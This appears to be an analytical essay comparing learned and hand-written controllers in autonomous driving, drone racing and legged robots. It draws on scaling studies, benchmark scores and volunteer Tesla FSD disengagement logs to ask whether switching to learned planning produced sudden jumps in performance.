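In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used about 4 million short recordings, totaling more than 30,000 hours. The open-loop error fell smoothly, by about 12 percent with each doubling of the data. In the closed-loop test, the model drove through 100 scenes reconstructed from real drives. Scores for efficiency and for following the route rose steadily, while the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The two tests used different scenes, which may partly explain why their results differ.

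Zheng's team got faster improvement by training on more examples of two rare manoeuvres that the model handled badly, one of which was joining a main highway from a side road. With the total amount of data held constant, doubling the number of examples of each cut the open-loop error in those manoeuvres by 10 to 17 percent, and quadrupling it cut the error by 23 to 33 percent. A few thousand well-chosen recordings could therefore produce a sudden improvement that owners notice at one awkward merge, even if average performance over all driving barely changed.

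Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found closer agreement between the two kinds of test. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving, then had them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As training compute increased, the number of failures fell towards a floor, following a power law.

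In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained an imitation model, which learned by copying recorded drivers. It had fewer collisions and road departures as the data grew, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. With 10,000 scenes, this model collided much less often and covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals.

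| Study | What the model receives | How it learns | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | Imitation | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and laser scans | Imitation | Safety gains slow after 200,000 recordings |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions of road users, lanes and traffic lights | Imitation | Failures keep falling, towards a floor |
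| Jeon and colleagues | Positions of vehicles and roads | Imitation | Levels off after about 20,000 scenes |
| Jeon and colleagues | Positions of vehicles and roads | Reinforcement learning | Nearly complete progress by 10,000 scenes |

Baniodeh's team argue that open-loop and closed-loop results disagreed in earlier studies because those studies compared models of different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale of one design. That may explain what Dauner and colleagues found, but Naumann's and Zheng's teams also scaled one design and still saw the two tests diverge. The explanation also fits poorly with the results in *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025). They shrank models that predict other road users' movements, and in some cases versions with up to 86 percent fewer parameters led to equal or better driving.

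The inputs probably matter more. Waymo's model receives a list of objects and their positions, which looks much the same in a simulator as on the road, whereas NVIDIA's model has to interpret artificial images. Waymo's model therefore isn't end to end in the sense used here. Waymo's test was also easier to pass. At 100 km/h a car covers 833 metres in 30 seconds, so a test of that length would often end before NVIDIA's model left the road. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure are departures from the human's progress, so its closed-loop test partly measures imitation, as an open-loop test does. Waymo's model also draws 128 possible plans at each step and chooses one close to the rest, which filters out the occasional bad plan, while NVIDIA's computes a single path.

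Jeon's imitation model levelled off even though it received positions instead of images, so artificial images can't be the only cause of a plateau. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model practises in the situations that its own mistakes create, but the model can still fail in unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained models by having them drive among copies of themselves for up to 100 billion steps. The simpler of two versions almost never caused a collision among those copies. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the simple distance-keeping rule, and that rate did not fall steadily with more training.

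None of these studies reports an amount of data or a model size at which the driving suddenly became much better. Such a threshold could lie beyond the range they covered, or it could affect an ability that their average scores hide. Jeon's team looked for one such ability by training simple classifiers to read, from the model's internal activity, its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. As the data grew, the models became better at ignoring distant traffic. But even with more data, the signal for a vehicle they were about to hit became strong only in the last second before the collision, too late to avoid it. The team also altered the internal predictions in 181 cases, usually to put another vehicle in the car's path and in 34 cases to correct a mistake. The planned path changed in 113 cases, so the plans do depend on these predictions, and earlier anticipation could plausibly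 make the driving safer.

### Rules against learning on the same roads

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that two rule-based planners outscored the best learned planner in reactive traffic on Val14, a widely used benchmark of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The learned planner scored 72 out of 100, a distance-keeping rule from more than twenty years earlier scored 77, and the team's own hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92. PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, creates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path with other road users keeping their current speed and direction, then chooses the one with the best mix of safety, progress and comfort.

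PDM-Closed had advantages that a real car lacks. nuPlan gives every planner, including the learned ones, a detailed map and the exact positions of all objects, and the formula that PDM-Closed uses to rank paths closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. The benchmark therefore compared two ways of planning without involving cameras. The result is only indirect evidence about the change from FSD v11 to v12.

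Learned planners have since caught up. The scores below come from Dauner's team and three 2026 papers: *G2DP*, Look's *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and *Mosaic* by Le Large, Steiner and colleagues.

| Planner | Published by | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | 2023 | Imitation | 73 | 72 | Dauner and colleagues |
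| PDM-Closed | 2023 | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 | Le Large and colleagues |
| PlanTF | 2024 | Imitation | 84.3 | 77.0 | *G2DP* |
| Diffusion Planner | 2025 | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | *G2DP* |
| CaRL | 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | Look |
| GIGAFLOW | 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Not given | 93.8 | Le Large and colleagues |
| FlowDrive | 2026 | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | Le Large and colleagues |
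| Mosaic | 2026 | Hand-written and learned | 95.6 | 94.2 | Le Large and colleagues |

Among the imitation planners, reactive scores rose in modest steps, from 72 to 77, 83 and 85. Reinforcement learning brought a bigger improvement. GIGAFLOW fell 6.2 points short of a perfect score, about a third of Diffusion Planner's shortfall. This is the closest thing to a jump in the table, but different groups developed the two planners, and both are learned. GIGAFLOW also trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, according to Distelzweig and colleagues. A developer that replaced PDM-Closed with the best learned planner would have lost about 20 points in 2023 and gained fewer than 2 in 2025.

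Many of the best systems still include rules. Adding a rule-based refinement step raised Diffusion Planner's reactive score from about 83 to 93, a larger gain than imitation planners had made in the year before. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves such mixtures out of its comparisons because they make it hard to tell how good the learned part is. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), many leading learned planners still struggle to match the reliability of hand-written ones. Mosaic, which has the highest scores in the table, runs PDM-Closed alongside a version of FlowDrive that already includes some rules. At every step, it rejects plans that would cause a collision and chooses the better of those that remain. Mosaic caused 16 collisions on Val14, compared with 25 for each planner alone.

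Whether a rule-based or a learned planner scores higher depends on the scenes. Distelzweig's team argue that a planner can nearly solve Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions. They compiled two harder sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings, one chosen at random and the other for as much interaction between vehicles as possible. In traffic that followed the distance-keeping rule, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 64 on the random scenes and 24 on the interactive ones, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 59 and 47. On these figures, replacing the rule-based planner with the learned one would raise the overall score only if more than about 18 percent of the scenes were interactive.

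Choosing scenes by one planner's failures skews the comparison further. Look notes that another nuPlan set, Test14-hard, consists of scenes that are difficult for PDM-Closed. Diffusion Planner scores 11 points higher than PDM-Closed on the non-reactive version of Test14-hard, but 3 points lower on Val14.

### Putting the rules back

Look did the opposite, replacing a learned planner with hand-written ones. It started with UniAD, a research model that learns to plan a path from camera images and then adjusts the path to avoid predicted obstacles. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and tested sixteen textbook planners in place of its own, without giving them a detailed map. The cars drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images and puts other cars in the way. This comparison is fairer than nuPlan's because the hand-written planners had to cope with the same perception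 errors as the learned one.

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen overstates the gain somewhat, but the runner-up reached 41.0, and Look had adjusted all the planners on different data beforehand. Most of the advantage came from simple situations. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in its way in 31 of 80 scenes, while the best textbook planner did so in 13. When another car steered straight at the planner's car, the rules gave no advantage.

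UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those, so UniAD's planner was responsible for at least 17 percent of these crashes. Eliminating that share would increase the distance between crashes by a factor of only 1.2. A perfect choice between rules and learning would therefore not have produced a tenfold gain in this system unless the planner was responsible for many more of the crashes. At least one newer learned model, WA-JEPA, also did better than the rules, scoring 44.9 on the same scenes.

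The definition of a collision can reverse a comparison between planners. In an open-loop test, one of Look's planners collided in 0.14 percent of cases by a strict measure, compared with 0.53 percent for UniAD's planner. By a coarser measure that others have used, the rates were 0.75 percent for Look's planner and 0.28 percent for UniAD's.

### From a few hours of simulation to a released car

Val14's 1,118 scenes last 15 seconds each, less than five hours in total. Twenty-five collisions in that time is about one every 11 minutes. A driver-assistance system that needs a critical takeover every 200 miles would average 0.75 takeovers in five hours at 30 miles per hour. It would have none about half the time, and a version ten times as good would probably have none either. A benchmark this short can rank research models that fail often, but it can't measure a jump between releases that rarely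 fail.

The simulators also leave out some of the situations in which people take over. Jeon's team excluded scenes with traffic lights, and Distelzweig's benchmark doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so neither would show an improvement in stopping at red lights. In nuPlan, objects can appear suddenly in front of a car that drives faster than the human did. Traffic that replays a recording doesn't react to the car, and traffic that follows the distance-keeping rule is unrealistically passive.

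The hand-written planners in these contests are also poor substitutes for v11's. PDM-Closed had perfect perception and couldn't change lanes, while FSD relies on cameras and changes lanes routinely. A developer could test its last release with a hand-written planner and its first end-to-end release on the same scenes, with enough simulated miles to count rare failures. None of these studies had access to two such releases.

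## Robots and drones whose engineered controllers were replaced

Robotics researchers can test an old controller and a new one on the same machine and the same task, which outsiders can't do with v11 and v12. They can also repeat the task dozens of times, because a crash rarely costs much more than a repair. Most of the learned controllers below aren't fully end-to-end, because they receive estimates of position and speed instead of camera images and replace only the part of the system that decides how to move.

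### Two ways to fly through a gate

Many engineered controllers for fast robots use model predictive control (MPC), which relies on equations that engineers write for how the machine responds to its motors. On a drone, the controller measures position and speed, uses the equations to predict where a series of commands would take the drone over the next moment, and adjusts the series to minimize a penalty. In racing, this penalty usually grows with the drone's distance from a path that another program planned beforehand. The controller carries out only the first command, then measures again and repeats the calculation, many times a second.

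Reinforcement learning does most of the computing before the flight. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a small neural network, known as a policy, that turns the drone's current state directly into commands. At each step of a simulated flight, the policy earned

reward = *d*(before) − *d*(now) − 0.01 × rotation rate,

where *d* is the distance to the centre of the next gate. A crash cost 10 points, and finishing the race earned 10. A drone that moved from 3.0 to 2.8 metres away while rotating at 5 radians per second would score 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. An untrained policy soon crashes. The training program tries many slightly different commands, makes the ones that led to higher totals more likely, and repeats this until the drone flies the track quickly. Song's team could also vary the simulated drone's thrust and drag between attempts, so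 that the policy would cope with a real drone that didn't match the equations. Training took minutes on a workstation.

### One drone, three controllers

Song's team compared the policy with two MPC methods, trajectory tracking and contouring control, on a track designed by a professional pilot. Trajectory tracking follows a path with a fixed time for every point, and computing that path takes hours. Contouring control follows a path without fixed times and balances progress along the path against distance from it. In simulation, the team started each controller from 50 random positions, first with the simple equations that all three relied on and then with more realistic aerodynamics. The team then flew a real racing drone.

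| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

With the simple equations, the learned policy was the slowest of the three, but it always finished. Its advantage grew when the drone no longer behaved as the equations predicted. On the real drone, it failed less than a third as often as contouring control, but its laps were only 3 percent faster. Song's team did no tuning after the simulation, so this gain came with the switch to the learned policy.

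But the comparison puts the engineered controllers at a disadvantage because it ran them close to the drone's limits, whereas their developers had flown them more cautiously on real drones. With a cap on thrust, trajectory tracking took 6.12 seconds and succeeded every time. After an expert tuned contouring control at the track, it averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned policy beat those times by 13 and 8 percent respectively, but it failed in 15 percent of its flights, so a team that cared only about finishing would have kept thrust-capped trajectory tracking.

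Song's team also investigated why the policy won. They used reinforcement learning to train another policy on the same cost as MPC, the distance from the timed path. It followed the path less closely than MPC did, and both performed badly with realistic aerodynamics, so reinforcement learning was no better at solving the same problem. Next, the team kept the learning method and changed only the goal, without varying thrust or drag in training. With realistic aerodynamics, the policy trained to follow the timed path failed, while the one rewarded for progress passed every gate. A drone rewarded for progress can take any line to the next gate that works from its current position, so it doesn't have to cut corners to catch up when it falls behind a timed path.

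This result supports Elluswamy's argument against separate modules, since the planner's path limited the drone's performance when the controller had to follow it. The result applies less well to a driving model that learns by copying people, because such a model is trained to resemble recorded driving. That objective is a substitute for good driving, much as the timed path was a substitute for a fast lap.

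Other studies have exaggerated the benefit of learning by preparing the engineered controller badly. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues reviewed comparisons in which drones had to follow a moving target in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025). Researchers usually trained the learned controller for a precise objective, and sometimes on the same task used in the test. They tuned the engineered controller by hand, often while the drone hovered, or used the one in a commercial drone's firmware. In some cases the learned controller also had better information about the path ahead.

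Kunapuli's team gave the learned and engineered controllers the same objective, data and information, and most of the advantage of learning disappeared. The engineered controller was a fixed formula for correcting errors in position and orientation, and an automatic search chose its eight settings. The learned controller recovered faster from a bad starting position, but the engineered one then followed the target more closely. The learned controller did better on agile tasks and the engineered one on slower tasks.

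### Racing against people

In June 2022, Song's policy beat three professional pilots, who had practised on the track for a week, in time trials. Motion-capture cameras gave it a nearly perfect estimate of its position, and it reacted with less delay than a person. Swift, a drone that Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, used an onboard stereo camera to beat champion-level pilots in 2022. Because the opponents were people, these races show how good the learned controllers had become, but not how much better they were than the engineered ones they replaced.

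A record of top speeds is more useful for that. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists the speeds that autonomous drones reached in successive competitions and in the Swift races.

| Year | Event or system | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Robotics conference, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2017 | Robotics conference, Vancouver | 0.7 m/s |
| 2018 | Robotics conference, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
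| 2019 | Robotics conference, Macau | 2.5 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot, a series with a $1 million prize | 9.2 m/s |
| 2022 | Swift | About 22 m/s |
| 2025 | MonoRace, Abu Dhabi | 28.2 m/s |

At the four conferences, the top speed doubled about every 18 months. AlphaPilot, which had standardised drones and far more prize money, then brought nearly three years of progress at that rate in one year. Three years later, Swift was 2.4 times as fast as the AlphaPilot winner, while the earlier trend predicted a fourfold gain. By this measure, the learned controller that first beat champions wasn't a jump. The trend is rough, because the tracks and drones differed and no drone can keep doubling its speed between gates. Still, beating a champion is a threshold, and drones had been getting faster for years before one crossed it.

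MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with a single camera and motion sensors. The organisers banned outside positioning systems. Drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide. A learned network sent commands to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. De Croon, one of the developers, explains in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that this network was not trained on images. A separate system, part learned and part engineered, estimated the drone's position from the camera.

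MonoRace eliminated three human champions in a knockout. It won the first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds while its opponents recorded no time, and neither side recorded a time in the final. The fastest human time in the other knockout races was 19.14 seconds. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's drone, which had separate planning and control modules. It reached 43 km/h in the solo time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the competition track. The controllers could explain that difference, but the teams also had different vision software and accepted different risks.

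Bahnam's team used six learned networks during the competition, trained with different rewards and different amounts of random variation. The fastest finished in about 16.6 seconds and the most reliable in about 23, so changing from one learned network to another could shorten the time by at least 28 percent. That is more than Song's team gained by replacing MPC, although some of the gain came from accepting more risk. The network that won the time trial crashed in two of its first four flights because hard turns overloaded the accelerometer. The team then replaced the faulty readings with predictions from equations, and the next three flights succeeded. This fix changed an engineered part of the system after the switch to learning, but seven flights are too few to measure how much it helped.

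A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship, in January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, reports that he and a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the ninth. The fastest autonomous lap took 12.03 seconds, but the release doesn't describe the track, so this time can't be compared with the two-lap times of 2025. The organisers credit software for almost all of the progress since the first season, but they don't say how much came from new controllers and how much from better tuning.

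### Legged robots

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared engineered and learned controllers on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. In a 30-second test, the robot received a new random command for speed and direction every two seconds. The best earlier engineered controller missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.231 m/s, and the learned one by 0.143 m/s. The paper reports that the engineered controller's error was about 95 percent higher, but these figures give 62 percent. The learned controller also used about 20 percent less mechanical power.

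In a separate test at steady forward speeds, the learned controller was five to seven times as accurate as the engineered controller's running gait and 1.5 to 2.5 times as accurate as its walking gait. Depending on the test and the gait, the same replacement could therefore count as a 1.6-fold or a sevenfold improvement.

The gain in top speed was smaller, with ANYmal's record rising 25 percent, from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s. The general-purpose learned controller only matched the old record, and a second network that the team had trained for speed set the new record. The engineered controller had raised the record by 50 percent, so the previous engineering advance increased top speed more than the switch to learning did.

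Learning also gave ANYmal the new ability to get up after a fall, which Hwangbo's team believed no robot of similar complexity had done. The recovery policy worked on its first attempt on the real robot. After the team relaxed the limits on joint speed, the policy succeeded from all nine starting positions they tried. Nine successes out of nine are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

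These gains also depended on a better simulator. ANYmal's motors are hard to describe with equations, so the team trained another network to imitate them, using less than four minutes of recorded data. When they instead trained a walking policy with motor equations they had spent more than a week adjusting, the robot fell before completing a step. Without the learned motor model, replacing the engineered controller would have made ANYmal worse.

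In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a later learned system enabled ANYmal to climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high. Speed rose more on Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports a learned controller running at more than 5.2 m/s, over three times the standard controller's maximum speed. However, the standard controller has to work safely for customers on stairs and wet floors, so its maximum may be a poor guide to how fast an engineered controller could run.

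### Software that customers received

Spot is also the most similar of these robots to a car that receives software updates. Its older software ran dozens of MPC controllers at once, each with a different pattern of steps, and scored their results to choose one. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with this system. Engineers found it hard to change the scoring to prevent one kind of fall without risking others. In release 4.0, Boston Dynamics added a learned policy for this part of the decision and kept a model-based controller to carry out the decision.

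Before the release, the company ran more than a million training simulations and tested the policy on robots that together walked over 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell, engineers recreated the fall in simulation, if they could, and used it for further training or testing. So the first learned version that customers received had already been corrected repeatedly. Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip* quotes Kumar, an engineer who works on Spot, as saying that when a behaviour succeeds in simulation and the team then tries it on the robot, "it never works the first time".

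Boston Dynamics says that Spot became less likely to fall, but it doesn't give the new fall rate. Its test fleet is large enough to measure one. If robots running the old software fell once every 300 hours, four weeks of testing would produce about 27 falls, and the same amount of testing with software that halved the rate would produce about 13. The ratio of the new rate to the old would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93, so four weeks with each version would be just enough to detect a halving.

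There is even less evidence for humanoids. Figure AI claims in *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) that a learned whole-body controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The company trained the controller on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and with reinforcement learning in simulation. Like Tesla's count of deleted code, the line count measures how much the software changed. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure published no error rates and didn't disclose how many attempts its demonstration took.

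### Failed replacements

Researchers seldom write a paper about a learned controller that turned out worse than the one it was meant to replace, so nobody knows how many such failures there have been. Suppose ten laboratories replace a robot's engineered controller with a learned one. Four halve their robot's rate of falls, six double it, and only the first four publish. A reader of the published papers would conclude that replacement halves the rate, although most of the robots got worse.

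Papers about successes do report some failures. Hwangbo's team described the policies that couldn't take a step, since those failures showed why the motor network mattered. If that network had also failed, the project might have gone unpublished. The uneven comparisons that Kunapuli's team found also tilt published results towards successes, because a learned controller more easily looks good enough to publish when it is compared with a weak engineered one. Companies have even less reason to publicise a replacement they tried and abandoned.

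### From a lap to a road

Reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage when a machine has almost no thrust or grip to spare. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which reviews racing and drifting, calls it the strongest demonstrated approach under those conditions, and Kunapuli's results for agile flight support this. Better control at a vehicle's limits wouldn't help much in ordinary driving, such as at a four-way stop, where a car uses little of its tyres' grip and the difficulty is predicting what other road users will do.

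A race track also stays the same, and a racing policy can train on it millions of times, but small changes can still make the policy fail. After the 2026 final, a researcher on the losing team told Khaleej Times that, unlike Kim's drone, theirs could not recover after a collision, and that unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera. In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

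The average simulated times of MonoRace's networks closely matched their real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out errors in the vision system. A developer that chose a driving model by its simulated crash rate could misjudge the model's safety for the same reason.

Racing drones also fail far more often than cars. MonoRace's most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, or roughly one failure per three minutes of flight, although hardware faults or development work caused most of the failures. Like the short simulator benchmarks, a test of 43 flights would miss most rarer faults. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 flights would have a 4 percent chance of showing up.

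## What volunteer drivers' logs show

For years Tesla has withheld its own figures on how often drivers take over, as Electrek (2025) complains. The main substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners upload logs of their drives. Its records run from v10 to v14, so they cover the change from hand-written to learned planning. But the drivers choose their own routes, and each decides what counts as dangerous.

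### How a drive gets into the tracker

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the first people to test FSD, runs the tracker, which he developed with help from a Canadian Tesla owner. Drivers enter each problem on the car's touchscreen as it happens, and the car stores the entries until the drivers can upload them (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The top contributors get weekly recognition, which makes logging a friendly competition.

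The *FSD Community Tracker* counts a disengagement when a driver steers to stop the car crossing a lane, brakes because the car is slowing too late, or presses the accelerator because the car has braked hard for no reason and might be hit from behind. It doesn't count a light tap on the accelerator to get a hesitant car moving, which it calls an "intervention". Drivers decide whether each disengagement was critical, and they can reasonably disagree. If the car drifts towards a turning lane with a lorry alongside, one driver might log a non-critical disengagement for being in the wrong lane, and another might log a critical one for an unsafe action. If more drivers like the second join, miles per critical disengagement fall even though the software hasn't changed.

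Musk has twice cited the tracker approvingly, and Electrek infers from this that the tracker's figures must roughly match Tesla's internal ones. His citations are weak evidence of a match, because he cited the figures when they looked good.

The group of contributors is small. Roth extracted the tracker's data for a blog post in June 2026 and found 387 drivers, while Tesla offered a free trial of v14.2 to about 1.5 million cars. The results also vary widely by place. In Roth's breakdown, drivers averaged 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. In eight other states and provinces, including Nevada and British Columbia, drivers logged about 99,500 miles in total with no critical disengagements, though at v14's average rate they would have had about 51.

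Harder roads could explain some of this variation, as Roth suggests for California and Oregon. With so few contributors, a state's figure may also depend on how readily one or two people take over. In either case, a simple Poisson interval is too narrow for these data. The figures for Texas and Oregon differ by a factor of 32, which is larger than the gain from any release, so a few active new contributors in Oregon could make an improved version look worse than the one before it.

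### How the first figures held up

The dashboard refreshes every three hours, so people can quote a score for a new version within days of its release. Those early scores have often been too high. The dashboard showed 448 miles per critical disengagement for v12.3, then 194 for the later build v12.3.6. It first showed 744 miles for v12.5, but by February 2025 Electrek put the average of the v12.5 builds at 183.

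v13 and v14 followed less regular paths. The early v14.1 figure below comes from Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*, and the early v13.2.9 figure from Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*. The later figures for v13 and v14 come from Roth.

| Version | Earlier miles per critical disengagement | Later figure |
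|---|---|---|
| v12.3 | 448 | 194 (v12.3.6) |
| v12.5 | 744 | 183 |
| v13.2, all builds | 489, on about 15,000 miles | 444 |
| v13.2.9 | 342, on 40,000 miles | 395 |
| v14.1 | 732, on just over 4,000 miles | 9,263 |

Chance explains only a small part of the falls. Miles per event is undefined until the first event, so the early scores leave out the luckiest drivers, but a small count can still make the remaining scores too high. Suppose a version averages one critical disengagement per 500 miles, and volunteers have driven it for 1,000 miles. The score is 1,000 if they have had one event, 500 if they have had two, and 333 if they have had three. Averaged over every outcome with at least one event, the score is 577, or 15 percent too high. By comparison, v12.5's first score was about four times its later one.

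The early-access group probably explains more, because its drivers are experienced and less critical. People also tend to repeat startling scores more than ordinary ones, so the early figures that become widely known are likely to be good partly by chance.

Even a finished version doesn't have one agreed score. Electrek gives 183 miles for v12.5, while Roth's data give 273. Electrek doesn't say whether it pooled the miles of all the builds or averaged their separate scores, which can give quite different answers. By Electrek's figures, v13 scored 2.7 times as high as v12.5, about half the improvement Tesla had promised, compared with 1.6 times as high by Roth's.

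Later in 2025, Electrek argued that v13 had become worse during the year. Version 13.2.9 had 342 miles per critical disengagement, while the other v13.2 builds averaged more than 500 over more than 50,000 miles. That works out to about 117 critical disengagements for v13.2.9 and 100 for the others. The newer build's rate was about 1.5 times as high, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 1.9, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A change in drivers or roads still could, and the figure for v13.2.9 had risen to 395 miles by the time Roth collected his data.

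### Five builds with more data

Roth chose the build with the most data from each major version, to avoid the unstable early scores. His series looks like steady progress that speeds up at the end, but the dates in his code are wrong for most of the builds.

| Build | Planner | Car computer | Miles per critical disengagement | Roth's date | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | Mostly hand-written | HW3 | 128 | Start of 2022 | Mid-2022 |
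| 11.4.4 | Mostly hand-written | HW3, some HW4 | 208 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2023 |
| 12.6.4 | Learned | HW3 | 209 | Mid-2023 | Early 2025 |
| 13.2.9 | Learned | HW4 | 395 | Mid-2024 | May 2025 |
| 14.2.2.5 | Learned | HW4 | 1,051 | Late 2025 | Around the end of 2025 |

Roth's date for 12.6.4 is earlier than when Tesla first released any v12 to customers. Hetzner dates 13.2.9 to May 2025, shortly before Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service. The other dates are estimates based on when each major version came out.

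The change to a learned planner comes between the second and third rows, and miles per critical disengagement hardly moved. With the likely dates, performance had been doubling about every 1.4 years under the hand-written planners. Continuing that trend for another year and a half would have brought it to about 430 miles by early 2025. In years of progress,

excess = 1.4 × log₂(209/208) − 1.5 ≈ −1.5 years.

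Version 12.6.4 fell short of the earlier trend, so it shows no sign of a jump. This estimate is rough because the trend has only two points, the minimum that AI Impacts accepts.

The older HW3 computer might have limited 12.6.4's performance. Developments Today's *169,000 Miles of Tesla FSD Experience* describes an owner still running that build on HW3. Electrek's *I tested Tesla's latest 'mind blowing' Full Self-Driving v14* describes the reviewer's HW3 car as stuck on v12 because the computer had reached its limits. But most Teslas had HW3 when v11 came out, so the comparison between 11.4.4 and 12.6.4 is fairly even. On the same type of computer, replacing the hand-written planner in the city and later on the highway seems to have reduced critical disengagements little or not at all.

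Earlier v12 builds, some of them on HW4, show similar results. Roth reports 177 miles for v12.3 and 273 for v12.5, compared with 208 for v11. These figures could still hide a real gain if v12 attracted stricter contributors, or if drivers trusted it on roads where they would have switched v11 off.

The step from 12.6.4 to 13.2.9 is harder to interpret. The two builds came out a few months apart for different computers, so the rise from 209 to 395 is a difference between two groups of cars in the same year. Roth dates the builds a year apart, which makes the difference look like progress over time.

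The logs do show a gain well above the earlier trend with v14. From mid-2022 to May 2025, miles per critical disengagement rose from 128 to 395, doubling about every 1.8 years. At that rate, the figure would have reached about 490 by the end of 2025, but it was 1,051 for version 14.2.2.5. That gain took roughly seven months and equals about 2.6 years of progress at the earlier rate, an excess of two years. Comparing all v13.2 builds with all v14.2 builds instead gives an excess of about 1.6 years. By the definition used here, v14 is a candidate for a jump, although it replaced one learned planner with another.

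Another baseline is the Electrek reviewer's forecast that v13's roughly 400 miles would rise to between 800 and 1,200 with v14. Version 14.2.2.5 is inside that range, while the average for all v14 builds, about 1,950 miles by June 2026, is well above it.

### Why a good straight-line fit can hide jumps

Roth describes FSD's progress as a curve with an R² of 0.93, meaning that the fitted line accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the scores on a logarithmic scale. It is tempting to conclude that there were no jumps. But consider software that never improves between major versions and doubles its miles per event at each one. If it has *k* levels of equal length, a straight line through its logarithms has

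R² = 1 − 1/*k*².

A line fitted to a staircase with four levels and three jumps would have an R² of 0.94. That is slightly better than the line's fit to Roth's data, even though all of the staircase's progress came in jumps.

The wrong dates also smooth the curve. Roth dates 13.2.9 to mid-2024, which gives Tesla about 17 months to get from 395 to 1,051 miles and shrinks the excess from two years to about 0.8. His projection, which has performance doubling every 0.97 years, gives the last point half of the total weight and each earlier point half the weight of the one after it. The last point is the average for all v14 builds, including 14.2.2.5, which is also the second-to-last point, so the two points with the most weight are not independent.

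### Gains and losses month by month

Roth's code also contains a monthly series for the percentage of drives without a critical disengagement. Subtracting each value from 100 gives the percentage of drives with at least one.

| Month | Drives with a critical disengagement | Newest major version |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 38.1% | v10 |
| December 2022 | 9.1% | v10 |
| March 2023 | 4.8% | v11 |
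| November 2023 | 17.8% | v11 |
| February 2024 | 4.1% | v12 |
| September 2024 | 8.9% | v12 |
| March 2025 | 4.1% | v13 |
| August 2025 | 11.4% | v13 |
| October 2025 | 4.3% | v14 |
| December 2025 | 0.8% | v14 |
| May 2026 | 1.8% | v14 |

The share of drives with a critical disengagement fell the most while Tesla's planners were still mostly hand-written, dropping eightfold between February 2022 and March 2023. Changes in who contributed logs may explain part of the fall, but it fits poorly with the idea that hand-written planners had stopped improving before Tesla replaced them. The share then nearly quadrupled by November 2023, which gives that idea some support if the software caused the rise.

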